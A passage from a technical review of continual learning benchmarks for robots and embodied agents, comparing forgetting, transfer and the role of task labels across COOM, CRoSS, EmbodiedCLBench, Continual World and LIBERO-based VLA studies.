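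*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark based on the video game *Doom*, separates changes in appearance from changes in the goal. In its "cross-domain" sequences, the agent always has to find and shoot enemies, while the walls, enemies and obstacles change. In its "cross-objective" sequences, the goal changes too, and the goals can conflict, as when one task rewards attacking enemies and another rewards hiding from them. The agent sees the scene in first person, chooses among 12 combinations of actions and trains for 200,000 steps per task.

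Success is scaled on each task so that an agent acting at random scores 0 and a standard agent trained on that task until it stops improving scores 1. The table shows results for eight tasks with changed appearance, eight with changed goals, and a harder version of the changed-goal tasks. ClonEx-SAC trains the policy to reproduce stored examples of its earlier behaviour.

| Method | Changed appearance | Changed goals | Changed goals, hard |
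|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| EWC | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| L2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| PackNet | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The printed formula averages over all of training, but values this high only make sense as scores from the end of training, because an agent can't do well on tasks it hasn't reached yet.

PackNet does well on both COOM and Continual World. L2 beat EWC on all three COOM sequences, although EWC was clearly better in Continual World. Perfect Memory scored 0.89 on both of COOM's four-task sequences, compared with only 0.12 in Continual World. Those four-task sequences are far shorter, at 800,000 steps compared with Continual World's 20 million, and Tomilin and colleagues give no Perfect Memory results for COOM's longer sequences.

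Sequential fine-tuning has a forgetting score of 0.10 on the hard sequence, compared with 0.48 on the ordinary version, because it had little performance to lose.

### Simulated robots with many small tasks

How much a robot forgets over ten tasks may be a poor guide to how much it would forget over a hundred, so *CRoSS* (Denker and Gepperth, 2026) provides much longer task sequences. They run in Gazebo, a simulator that many roboticists also use to prepare software for real machines. A small two-wheeled robot with a camera and a distance sensor is trained by reinforcement learning on either 150 line-following tasks or 125 object-pushing tasks.

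In the line-following tasks, the robot must stay on a coloured track and switch on the correct lamp for the colours it sees. In the pushing tasks, it must decide whether to push an object based on the object's shape, colour and symbol. Each task includes four tracks or objects, and only one changes between tasks, so the sequence is closer to gradual change than to the abrupt switches in most other benchmarks.

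The robot learned individual tasks well but forgot them over time. Its average reward per step on the first line-following task was 1.41 right after training, 1.05 after ten tasks and −0.54 after 150. On the first pushing task, total reward fell from 11.8 to −2.0 after 70 tasks but had recovered to 4.0 by the end. Denker and Gepperth report retention only for the first task in each of these two sequences, so it is unclear whether other tasks also recovered.

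CRoSS also includes a seven-joint arm that learns to move its hand to a series of target positions. The agent controls the hand directly in one version and sets each joint in another. Agents reached 100% success on every target when trained on it alone. After training on ten targets in sequence, average success with direct hand control was about 11% with a store of 5,000 past steps and 39% with the largest store. The largest store held 50,000 steps according to the results but 20,000 according to the setup section. Training takes 5,000 steps per target, so 50,000 steps would cover the entire sequence and 20,000 less than half of it.

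Denker and Gepperth tested only standard reinforcement learning algorithms with ordinary replay buffers. Their results show that the sequences cause forgetting, but not how well EWC, PackNet or other continual learning methods would perform on them.

Continual World is built on Meta-World, which runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator, so CRoSS is wrong to describe it as having no real physics engine. The ten arm tasks in CRoSS borrow names from Continual World, such as "hammer" and "shelf place", but each only requires the arm to reach a position, so success on "hammer" does not show that an agent can use a hammer.

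### Recognising objects and following instructions

Some datasets test a robot's vision but not its actions. CORe50 contains short videos of 50 household objects, filmed against different backgrounds, and OpenLORIS-Object contains robot recordings with changes in lighting, clutter, distance and how much of the object is hidden. A model learns from these recordings in stages and has to keep recognising earlier objects, or objects under earlier conditions.

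Household instruction-following sequences also test how an agent chooses its actions. Like CHORES, some of them take their tasks from ALFRED, a collection of simulated chores with written instructions and demonstrations. Either the type of chore or the type of room changes from one stage to the next, so an agent may forget, for example, how to heat food or how to find its way around a kitchen. As in CHORES, the agent chooses from a set of high-level actions and doesn't control a gripper.

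### Household agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model can learn without changing the model's weights, by keeping records of earlier attempts and reading them before the next one. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents can combine what they learned from simple household tasks to solve harder ones. It has 168 basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and 100 advanced tasks, such as tidying a room.

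A basic task consists of two interactions with objects and an advanced task of four. Each interaction takes three steps, for example walking to the cup, looking at it and picking it up, so the shortest solution takes six steps for a basic task and 12 for an advanced one. At every step, the agent gets an image and a list of possible actions, and it chooses one action. It fails if it needs over three steps more than the shortest solution.

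Before each advanced task, the agent practises two related basic tasks. It then keeps either the full record of both attempts or only its own short summary of skills. Huang and colleagues combined two language models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Harness | Model | Basic, no practice | Advanced, no practice | Advanced, full record | Advanced, skill summary |
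|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Qwen3.8-Flash | 58.9 | 8 | 44 | 33 |
| Hermes | GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.0 | 11 | 16 | 34 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Flash | 50.6 | 5 | 35 | 38 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Terra | 47.6 | 12 | 39 | 22 |
| Codex | Qwen3.8-Flash | 52.4 | 4 | 34 | 33 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 54.8 | 11 | 52 | 26 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.8-Flash | 42.9 | 3 | 27 | 31 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8 | 9 | 31 | 25 |

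On average, success on the advanced tasks rose from 8% to 35% with the full record and to 30% with the summary. Success was higher than the untrained agent's in all 16 comparisons, though the smallest gain, from 11 to 16 successes in 100 tasks, could easily be due to chance. Neither form of memory was consistently better.

It is less clear what the agents learned. In a follow-up experiment with two harnesses, practising one basic task raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, and practising up to six brought no consistent further gain. Experience also reduced the share of impossible actions by 13 to 20 percentage points. All the interactions follow a three-step pattern, so one practice task may be enough to teach an agent how the environment works, for instance that it has to walk to an object before picking it up. The gain may therefore come from this knowledge rather than from combining two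 skills. Practice on an unrelated basic task would help to separate the two explanations.

Experience still helped on longer tasks. On tasks with six interactions instead of four, one of the agents succeeded 4% of the time without practice, 32% with the full record and 26% with the summary.

The benchmark doesn't measure forgetting, because Huang and colleagues report only success rates and don't retest the basic tasks after the agent has moved on. The agent also has little opportunity to forget, because each advanced task comes with its own two practice tasks, which the researchers have already chosen as relevant. A household agent with a year of records would have to find the relevant ones itself, and some of the records would be out of date.

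The tests also leave out physical control. The environment is a prepared map of situations, and every valid choice leads to a fixed next situation. If the agent chooses "pick up the cup", the cup never slips. The tests therefore need few resources and are repeatable, but success shows only that the agent can select the right actions in the right order.

The AgentMemoryBench paper, *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, describes separate tests for improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and conflicting knowledge. The benchmark also mixes different kinds of tasks in one stream, but only some are embodied. The others involve programming, web use and long conversations.

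### The benchmarks side by side

No benchmark in the table combines camera images, continuous movement and returning tasks, all of which a household robot would face. The benchmarks also measure transfer differently.

| Benchmark | Sequence | Input | Learns from | Forgetting | Transfer | Tasks return | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | 10 tasks, twice | 12 coordinates | Reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continuous |
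| LIBERO | 10 tasks per suite | Images, instruction, joint readings | Demonstrations | Yes | Learning speed only | No | Continuous |
| CORA, Procgen | 6 games, five times | Images | Reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 fixed actions |
| CORA, CHORES | Four household sequences | Camera image, goal image | Reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 fixed actions |
| COOM | 4 or 8 tasks, or 8 tasks twice | First-person images | Reward | Yes | Yes | In the longest sequences | 12 fixed combinations |
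| CRoSS, wheeled robot | 125 or 150 tasks | Camera image, distance | Reward | First task only | No | Neighbouring tasks overlap | 4 or 18 fixed actions |
| EmbodiedCLBench | 2 basic tasks, then 1 advanced | Images, text | Records of its own attempts | No | Yes | No | Choice from a list |

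## How does telling the agent which task it faces change the comparison?

In Continual World, Wołczyk and colleagues gave every method they tested the identity of the current task. The arm's observations don't identify the task, so the benchmark specified which output layer the algorithm should use. A household robot may have to work out the task for itself.

### What an algorithm may be told

A task boundary signals that the task has changed but, unlike a task label, doesn't have to identify the new task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) treats the two as different kinds of help, because a label can help the agent choose how to act, while a boundary can signal when the learning process should protect what it has learned. An algorithm may also get one kind of help in training and another in testing.

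| Help | In training | In testing | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels throughout | Label | Label | A separate output layer or module for each task |
| Labels in training only | Label | Nothing | Sorting stored data by task, though the policy must work out the task when it acts |
| Boundaries only | Signal that the task has changed | Nothing | Freezing weights or starting a new data store at the right moment |
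| Occasional labels | Label for some of the data | Label in some trials, or none | Checking and correcting the algorithm's own guesses |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever the agent can infer from its own experience |

Only an agent in the last row is strictly task-agnostic. The rows are in approximate order, since a few labels may help an agent more or less than a complete set of boundaries.

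Lesort and colleagues ask about labels in training and in testing separately, which is enough to tell the first two rows apart. Their examples of continual learning include an agent that must learn several policies without knowing when its objective changes. An undetected change in the data does not always cause forgetting, although they write that it inevitably will. CLEAR, the replay method that did best on CORA's Atari games, needs neither labels nor boundaries, and Meinert and colleagues cite experiments in which it retained earlier skills. Other methods protect old knowledge at fixed intervals or when the training error plateaus.

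Knowing the number of tasks in advance also helps an agent. PackNet gives each task a fixed share of the network, which was 5% for the 20 stages of Continual World's main sequence, so a 21st task would have no weights left. An agent that knows the order of the tasks can also work out which one it faces by counting task boundaries.

An agent can't identify its current task by counting task changes if tasks return, unless it also knows which tasks repeat. In Continual World, a returning task gets a new output layer, so the "task label" is really a stage number and doesn't show that the task is an old one.

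In image classification, researchers often use three scenarios that Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias described in 2019, in *Three scenarios for continual learning*:

- **Task-incremental:** The model receives the task label in testing.
- **Domain-incremental:** The model gets no label in testing, but it doesn't need to identify the task, because the possible answers are the same in every task.
- **Class-incremental:** The model gets no label in testing and has to distinguish between classes from different tasks.

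The first row of the table corresponds to the task-incremental setting, which *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls the most common one in continual learning. The other rows could be either domain-incremental or class-incremental, since the three scenarios differ only in what happens during testing. The scenarios also fit robots imperfectly, because a class-incremental classifier can usually identify the class from the image, while a robot may face two tasks that look identical.

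### Two tasks that look the same

Suppose the arm faces a sliding door that always starts half open. Task 1 is to open it by moving left, and task 2 is to close it by moving right. The camera shows the same scene in both tasks, and a trial stops when the door is fully open or fully closed. With a task label, the policy can learn both movements and succeed every time.

Without a label, feedback or memory of earlier trials, the policy has to behave the same way in both tasks. If it moves left with probability p and right otherwise, it succeeds with probability p on task 1 and 1 − p on task 2. The average is

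(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 0.50,

whatever the value of p. A policy that sometimes fails to move the door at all would do worse, so 50% is the maximum. With ten tasks that look the same and need ten different movements, the maximum would be 10%.

The table shows what would happen if the arm learned each movement perfectly:

| Method | Task 1 after stage 1 | Task 1 at the end | Task 2 at the end | Final average | Drop on task 1 |
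|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning, no label | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Experience replay, no label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Experience replay, with label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Replay without a label and sequential fine-tuning both reach the 50% maximum, even though replay appears to forget half as much. Storing more demonstrations therefore wouldn't help. The 0.50 gap between replay with and without the label comes from missing information, although a forgetting score would count it as forgetting. A policy trained on both tasks at once would also score 0.50 without a label, so training one is a practical way to find out how much of a gap comes from learning the tasks in sequence.

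Meinert and colleagues describe an experiment by Samuel Kessler and colleagues that separates the two causes in another way. The agent keeps the incompatible policies in separate output layers and uses reward during testing to find the layer that fits. If one layer still solves the old task, the agent hasn't forgotten the skill, even if it sometimes picks the wrong layer. The method uses task boundaries in training, because it adds a layer and clears its stored data whenever the task changes.

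Memory can also make up for a missing label. Suppose the two door tasks alternate in blocks of ten trials, and the arm stores whether its last attempt earned a reward. If it repeats a movement that worked and switches after a failure, it fails only the first trial of each block and scores 90%. With blocks of two trials, it would score only 50%. A signal at each block boundary would raise the score to almost 100% in both cases, because with only two tasks, the next block is always the other task.

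A label-free agent's score therefore depends on the order of the test trials and on whether its memory carries over between them. If the experimenter picks the task at random before every trial, or clears the memory each time, remembering earlier rewards doesn't help.

An agent can find out sooner which task it faces if it receives rewards during the trial. The arm could nudge the door to the left, notice that its reward has fallen, and turn round before the door reaches the end. It could then solve both tasks every time, with a short delay. But unlike the arm given the label, it would still need a reward signal during testing.

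### How labels enter unnoticed

Task labels and boundaries are easy to overlook when they are built into the method or the code that runs the experiment. For example, a method with a separate output layer for each task uses the label to choose the layer, and each layer only has to produce the movements for one task. In the door example, one layer could always move left and the other always right, so the rest of the network wouldn't have to distinguish between the tasks.

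PackNet also needs the task label to choose a mask, which selects the weights for the current task. On CW10, Continual World's shorter sequence of ten tasks, PackNet reached a final success rate of 0.83. If it chose one of the ten masks at random, and the wrong ones never worked, it would score about 0.08 with the same weights.

EWC shares weights across tasks, but according to Meinert and colleagues, the original Atari agents also used scheduled blocks of games, a mechanism for recognising the current game, some game-specific parameters and separate data stores. The complete system's score therefore doesn't show how well EWC's weight penalty would work alone.

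Wołczyk and colleagues tested how much the separate output layers matter by replacing them with one shared layer and adding the task label to the network's input instead. The table gives their results for CW10.

| Method | Forgetting: separate layers | Forgetting: shared layer | Forward transfer: separate layers | Forward transfer: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
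| EWC | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| PackNet | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

EWC forgot much more with a shared layer, so the separate layers had been preventing some of its forgetting. PackNet still forgot nothing. Wołczyk and colleagues describe its performance as mostly unaffected, although its forward transfer fell from 0.38 to 0.24. That drop is hard to interpret because PackNet's forward transfer with separate layers is only 0.21 in their main CW10 results. The two separate-layer results should come from the same setup, yet they differ by 0.17, which is more than the 0.14 drop.

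The experiment only compares two ways of using the task label. It doesn't show what happens without labels, because the network still received one as input. In a test without labels, the policy would get neither the extra input nor the right mask.

The use of task boundaries is even easier to miss. In Continual World, even sequential fine-tuning uses them, because whenever the task changes, the code empties the store of recent experience, makes the arm act at random for 10,000 steps and resets the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights.

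These resets largely explain why earlier training on the same task sometimes helped so little. With the usual resets and a shared output layer, forward transfer from a task to itself averaged only 0.38. Keeping the stored experience raised the average to 0.58, and leaving out the random actions raised it to 0.61. On the object-pushing task, keeping the stored experience raised transfer from −0.03 to 0.64. An agent that missed the task boundary might have done better simply because it would have kept its useful experience.

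### How an agent without labels can win

Training may lead an agent to use a task label badly and perform worse, although in principle the agent could ignore the label. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* with 3RL, a method that combines experience replay with a recurrent network. The network summarises recent observations, actions and rewards, and the policy uses the summary in place of a label.

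They compared learning in sequence with learning all tasks at once, both with and without labels:

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in sequence, with replay | Plain replay; replay that chooses its own output layer; 3RL | Replay with the label as input; replay with one output layer per task |
| All tasks at once | The same three networks | The same two networks |

The replay method that chooses its own output layer is a useful control. It has as many output layers as there are tasks but receives no task labels, so it picks the layer whose policy is most confident. If the method that receives labels does better, the extra layers alone can't explain the difference. The control still gets some information about the tasks, because it is given their total number.

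Caccia and colleagues used two sequences of simulated robot arm tasks. CW10 had 10 tasks with a million training steps each, and MW20 had 20 tasks with 500,000 steps each, so both totaled ten million steps. They ran every method eight times.

3RL did best on both sequences, ahead of the methods that received task labels. On MW20, it was the only replay method that matched its own multitask version. That version had no labels either, so this comparison isolates the effect of learning in sequence. Comparing 3RL only with a multitask policy that had labels would have mixed that effect with the effect of the labels.

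Caccia and colleagues think that task labels encourage an agent to memorise a separate solution for each task. A numeric label doesn't indicate what two tasks have in common, so the agent has to discover this during training. An agent that uses recent experience can recognise, for example, that a new task starts with the same reach and grasp as an old one. It can then reuse the old movement and change direction only when the reward shows that it should push instead of pull.

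This might also reduce conflicts in training, where one task requires a weight to increase and another requires it to decrease. Caccia and colleagues measured conflict by how much the weight updates varied within a batch of training data. Across their experiments, success tended to be lower when conflict was higher (a correlation of −0.75). This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since something else could cause both the conflict and the poor performance.

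Experiments also ruled out some simpler explanations. Larger networks without recurrence did no better. When each task had its own policy, adding the recurrent network lowered performance by 8.2% on average, so it didn't simply make individual tasks easier to learn. The most important comparison here gave an agent both memory and labels by combining the recurrent network with separate, labelled output layers. This combination didn't help on CW10 either.

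3RL's win on CW10 should be interpreted with caution because 3RL and the other continual learners learned only four of the ten tasks: hammering, closing a faucet, pressing a handle and closing a window. Caccia and colleagues also used version 2 of Meta-World, which they say is why their scores are lower than those in the original benchmark.

3RL also needed a signal marking task boundaries during training in the MW20 runs that matched multitask training. It kept current and old data in separate stores so that at least a fifth of each update went to the current task. Caccia and colleagues suggest favouring recently collected data instead, which would remove the need for boundaries, but the agent might then behave differently just after a change of task.

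The recurrent network takes rewards as input, so it needs them in testing too. In Continual World, the reward depends on the task and on exact positions available from the simulator. A real arm would need some way to measure the same things while it works. The labelled policies did not receive rewards as input. 3RL's better performance therefore shows that memory and rewards together can help more than a label, but it is weaker evidence of how the agents would compare if none of them received rewards in testing.

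A simpler experiment suggests when the advantage is largest. Each task was to find the highest point of a mathematical function, and Caccia and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, the number of tasks and the length of training over about 80,000 runs. They averaged the middle half of each method's runs, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad settings. 3RL did better than replay with labels when training was short or the problem had many dimensions. Contrary to their expectations, its advantage didn't depend on the number of tasks.

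Among the best tenth of the runs, no clear pattern remained. At least in this experiment, the label-free method seems to have been easier to get working rather than capable of better results. A laboratory that tunes each method carefully might therefore find little difference.

### Is a written instruction a task label?

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) train VLA models by reinforcement learning on one task after another. They define each task by a reward and an instruction such as "open the drawer". They acknowledge that other researchers often hide the task from the agent, but consider it natural and necessary for a VLA policy to see the instruction.

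The door example supports giving the agent an instruction. If the arm's owner sometimes wants the door open and sometimes wants it closed, the agent can't tell which from a picture of the door, however much it learns. LIBERO-Goal has the same problem because only the goal changes between tasks. Without an instruction, a policy that could attempt only one of the ten goals per trial would average at most about 10% success. Hiding the instruction would make the test unfair without making it more realistic.

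Meinert and colleagues, who want agents to learn without labels or boundaries, also allow instructions. They think an instruction can be an ordinary part of the robot's surroundings as long as it describes the desired outcome without exposing a task identity defined by the experimenter. The two papers are closer than they first appear, because Hu and colleagues' argument concerns what the policy must know in order to act, and Meinert and colleagues' condition limits what else the instruction reveals.

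In practice, an instruction often reveals which task the agent faces. If every task has one fixed sentence, that sentence identifies the task as precisely as a task number would. If the sentence stays the same throughout a stage, an algorithm can also detect every boundary between stages by comparing each instruction with the previous one. At home, by contrast, the owner may ask for the drawer, then the bowl, then the drawer again within ten minutes, and phrase the request differently each time, so a new sentence doesn't mean that a new stage of training has begun.

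Whether an instruction works as more than a label also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues' small policies did no better with descriptions than with task numbers, so the descriptions were probably little more than labels to them. A VLA model can, in principle, follow an instruction that never appeared in the task sequence. Before any continual training, Hu and colleagues' model succeeded in 51.5% of trials on held-out tasks from LIBERO-Spatial.

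That result alone doesn't show that the model was following the instructions. With LIBERO-Spatial's two identical bowls, a policy that moved perfectly but chose a bowl at random would also succeed about half the time. A better test would keep the scene fixed and change the instruction to refer to the other bowl. If the arm still reached for the same bowl, the policy would not be following the instruction.

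Researchers could also test the policy with reworded instructions. A policy that has learned to treat each instruction as a fixed code will probably fail when "open the drawer" becomes "pull the drawer out". They could also replace the sentences with arbitrary codes in both training and testing. If success on the trained tasks stays the same, the policy didn't need the meaning of the words for those tasks, although it might for new ones.

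The learning algorithm may also use an instruction in ways that the policy doesn't. One method in Hu and colleagues' comparison adds separate weights for each new task. Its forgetting is exactly zero, and it scores exactly the same as the original model on held-out tasks. It apparently uses the matching added weights for each old task and the original weights for held-out ones, so it must be given information that identifies the task. The other methods use the instruction only to guide the policy, or at least don't need it to choose weights, so even if all the methods receive the same instruction, it doesn't help them equally.

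### Comparing methods with different amounts of help

The simplest rule is to rank methods only against others that receive the same help in training and testing. A paper can still put all the methods in one table if it groups them by the help they receive and lists the signals each one uses. The list should cover output layers, masks, data stores, resets and the number of tasks, because a statement such as "no task labels in testing" leaves most of these out.

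It is even more informative to test each method both with and without labels, and to do the same for multitask training. Suppose the three-task arm produces these final success rates:

| | All tasks at once | Tasks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Without labels | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Half of the 0.40 gap between the label-free sequence and the labelled multitask baseline comes from the missing labels, because multitask training without labels reaches only 0.70. Learning in sequence accounts for the other 0.20. A paper that reported only the label-free sequence and the labelled baseline might lead readers to attribute the whole gap to forgetting. With labels, learning in sequence lowers performance by only 0.10, so in this example the missing labels also make the sequence harder to learn.

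The label-free multitask score is a better reference for a label-free method than the score of a baseline that receives task labels. It isn't a strict upper limit, though, because multitask training can itself perform poorly, as it did in Continual World.

If a method can't run without task labels, researchers can add a program that guesses the task from what the agent observes, and report how often it is right. If the guess is right in 90% of trials and the agent always fails with the wrong task's mask, PackNet's score of 0.83 on CW10 would fall to about 0.75. Reporting both scores would show whether the method needs to protect its skills better or recognise tasks better.

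The time an agent takes to guess its task should count against it. A trial in Continual World lasts 200 steps, so an agent that tried each of ten masks for 15 steps to find the right one would have only 50 steps left for the task. It might also have knocked the object out of reach by then. The fairest test gives every agent the same time limit and includes the steps used to identify the task. The paper should also report any rewards the agent used in testing, its memory use and the extra computation.

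Labels also add work, because someone has to provide them. If a person has to select the right module at every task change, a robot that switches tasks 50 times a day needs 50 selections. An instruction that the owner would have given anyway adds no work. For a robot that takes spoken requests, a method that needs only the request may therefore be preferable to one that also needs a task number, even if its success rate is a few percentage points lower.

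## What else must be equal: pretraining, training signal and tuning?

Even when two methods receive the same information about the current task, their scores may not be comparable. In March 2026, two research groups published experiments in which they trained VLA models on LIBERO tasks in sequence, with an instruction for each task and no protection against forgetting. One group's models lost most of their old skills, while the other group's model lost about one percentage point.

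### Heavy forgetting and almost none

The heavy losses appear in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (the replay study). The researchers trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on demonstrations of a suite's ten tasks, one task at a time, for 10,000 steps each. They compared sequential fine-tuning with EWC and with experience replay, which stored 1,000 samples per task. A sample is a single moment from a demonstration, and 1,000 samples are about a fifth of a task's data. The table shows average success measured right after training on each task.

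| Model | Method | Object: success | Object: NBT | LIBERO-10: success | LIBERO-10: NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Sequential fine-tuning | 0.910 | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.562 |
| π0 | EWC | 0.910 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.543 |
| π0 | Experience replay | 0.898 | −0.007 | 0.586 | −0.070 |
| GR00T | Sequential fine-tuning | 0.964 | 0.752 | 0.852 | 0.758 |
| GR00T | EWC | 0.826 | 0.766 | 0.816 | 0.728 |
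| GR00T | Experience replay | 0.962 | 0.004 | 0.836 | 0.082 |

EWC hardly reduced forgetting, and it made GR00T worse at learning the LIBERO-Object tasks. Replay removed nearly all the forgetting and did little harm to learning.

Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning and OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model with seven billion parameters. They first trained the model on some demonstrations from the suite, so that it could already do the tasks some of the time. It then practised five of the suite's ten tasks in sequence, with 10,240 attempts per task (5,120 on LIBERO-Long) and a reward only for success. Training adjusted only LoRA's added weights. If W₀ is a frozen weight matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

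W = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. With r = 32, the value in the main experiments, a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights needs 256,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

The next table gives their results in percent. Dark experience replay trains the model to reproduce its own stored outputs, SLCA trains the pretrained image and language layers more slowly than the action head, and RETAIN keeps only half of each weight change.

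| Method | Spatial: final success | Spatial: NBT | Object: final success | Object: NBT | Long: final success | Long: NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 56.9 | – | 55.6 | – | 83.0 | – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 | 0.3 | 93.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 | −2.4 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 0.7 | 82.6 | 0.1 | 86.6 | 0.8 |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 | 0.6 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 88.8 | −0.2 |
| Dark experience replay | 73.4 | 4.7 | 89.1 | 0.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
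| Separate LoRA weights per task | 79.6 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| SLCA | 69.9 | −0.6 | 84.1 | −1.6 | 86.9 | −1.3 |
| RETAIN | 66.0 | 2.9 | 76.6 | 0.8 | 86.2 | 1.6 |
| Multitask training | 85.8 | – | 95.7 | – | 90.5 | – |

Sequential fine-tuning ended with the highest success of all the continual methods on every suite. Hu and colleagues calculate NBT only from the end of the sequence, unlike the replay study, but that can't explain the difference between a loss of 70 points and a loss of one.

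The three suites differ in how strong their evidence is. On LIBERO-Long the policy started at 83.0% and gained only 6.8 points, so it had little new skill to lose. LIBERO-Object is a better test because the policy gained 37.6 points and then lost 1.0. Hu and colleagues also varied the task order, the camera, the lighting, the model and the simulator, and NBT never rose above 1.6 points.

### Which differences matter?

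The two experiments share a benchmark but differ in almost everything else:

| | Replay study | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Demonstrations | Success or failure of the policy's own attempts |
| Weights updated | π0: the whole image encoder, and LoRA elsewhere. GR00T: the action head only | LoRA |
| Preparation | Large-scale pretraining | Large-scale pretraining, then 10 to 432 demonstrations from the LIBERO suite |
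| New data per task | About 5,000 samples | 5,120 or 10,240 attempts |
| Length of sequence | Ten tasks | Five tasks |

Hu and colleagues changed three parts of their setup, one at a time, on LIBERO-Spatial. They replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training on demonstrations, trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and replaced the VLA model with a 12-million-parameter policy.

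| Version | Success at start | Final success | NBT | Held-out tasks at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| All weights trained | 56.9 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Small policy | 66.8 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

They conclude that the large model, LoRA and reinforcement learning are all necessary, but the evidence is much stronger for reinforcement learning than for the other two. This can be seen from final success and NBT, which together limit how well each version can have done right after training. The small policy's final scores add up to 65.5 over five tasks, so its first four tasks averaged at most 16.4% at the end. Adding back the loss of 11.4 points gives at most 28% right after training, far below its starting level. The same calculation gives at most 50% for the version with all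 weights trained, probably also below its starting level. The version trained on demonstrations must have averaged at least 91% right after training.

Only the demonstration-trained version clearly learned the tasks and then forgot them. The training itself seems to have gone wrong in the other two. One possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Hu and colleagues used the same rate in both versions, although training all the weights usually requires a lower rate than LoRA does.

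Another of their experiments fits this explanation. LoRA with r = 512 changed the weights in about as many independent directions per layer as full training did (303 against 325), yet its NBT was only 0.6. Hu and colleagues point out that full training spread its changes much less evenly across layers, but those changes were also ten times as large by their measure of total size. Repeating full training at several lower learning rates would show whether LoRA is needed or smaller changes would be enough.

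The training signal therefore explains most of the apparent conflict. Both groups found that VLA models forget heavily when they learn from demonstrations in sequence, and only Hu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning. The replay study also shows that LoRA or frozen layers alone don't prevent this forgetting. π0 used LoRA for its language and action parts and still forgot, and GR00T forgot even more with its image and language parts completely frozen. GR00T's forgetting must have come from its action head, since nothing else changed.

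The comparison of training signals is also imperfect because the supervised version trained for 600 steps on 432 demonstrations, far less data than the reinforcement learning version collected. But the replay study found similar forgetting after 10,000 steps per task, so the short training is unlikely to have caused the forgetting.

Hu and colleagues explain the effect by looking at which actions each kind of training can strengthen. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. Supervised training moves the weights in the direction

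∇ log π(a | s), for actions a in the demonstrations,

which makes the demonstrated action more likely even if the policy would almost never have chosen it. That can require large changes to the policy. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

A × ∇ log π(a | s), for actions a that the policy itself chose,

where A, the advantage, is positive if the attempt went better than usual and negative if it went worse. An action that the policy never tries gets no reinforcement, so the policy tends to change gradually from what it already does.

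In their algorithm, GRPO, the policy attempts a task in groups of eight, and each attempt gets an advantage A = (R − μ) / σ, where R is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and the group provides no training signal. Training on a mastered task therefore nearly stops by itself, which may limit forgetting.

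The same formula shows why starting competence matters. If a policy succeeds 57% of the time, only about 1% of groups have identical outcomes, but if it succeeds 2% of the time, 85% of groups contain only failures. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the policy started neither near zero nor near its maximum, and they didn't vary starting competence separately. Their result is about improving skills that a policy partly has, and it doesn't show that a robot could learn ten entirely new skills this way without forgetting.

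The method needs no demonstrations from earlier tasks, but it still needs a lot of data. At one minute per attempt, including the reset, the 10,240 attempts per task would occupy a real robot for 171 hours. A laboratory that already has demonstrations could store a fifth of them and use replay instead.

The choice of trainable weights can also change which method performs best. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu, 2026) compared five continual learning methods on five image classification datasets, with 11 task orders per dataset. It tested each method with five choices of trainable layers, ranging from the last block to the whole network, and the rankings often changed with the choice. Training more layers was also associated with larger weight changes and more forgetting. The other settings were held fixed, so some of the ranking changes could have come from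 settings that suited one choice of layers better than another. Either way, comparing a method that trains the whole network with one that trains only LoRA weights doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

### What does pretraining contribute?

The replay study also compared the two VLA models with three small policies that had little or no pretraining. The table gives averages over LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal for different numbers of stored samples per task.

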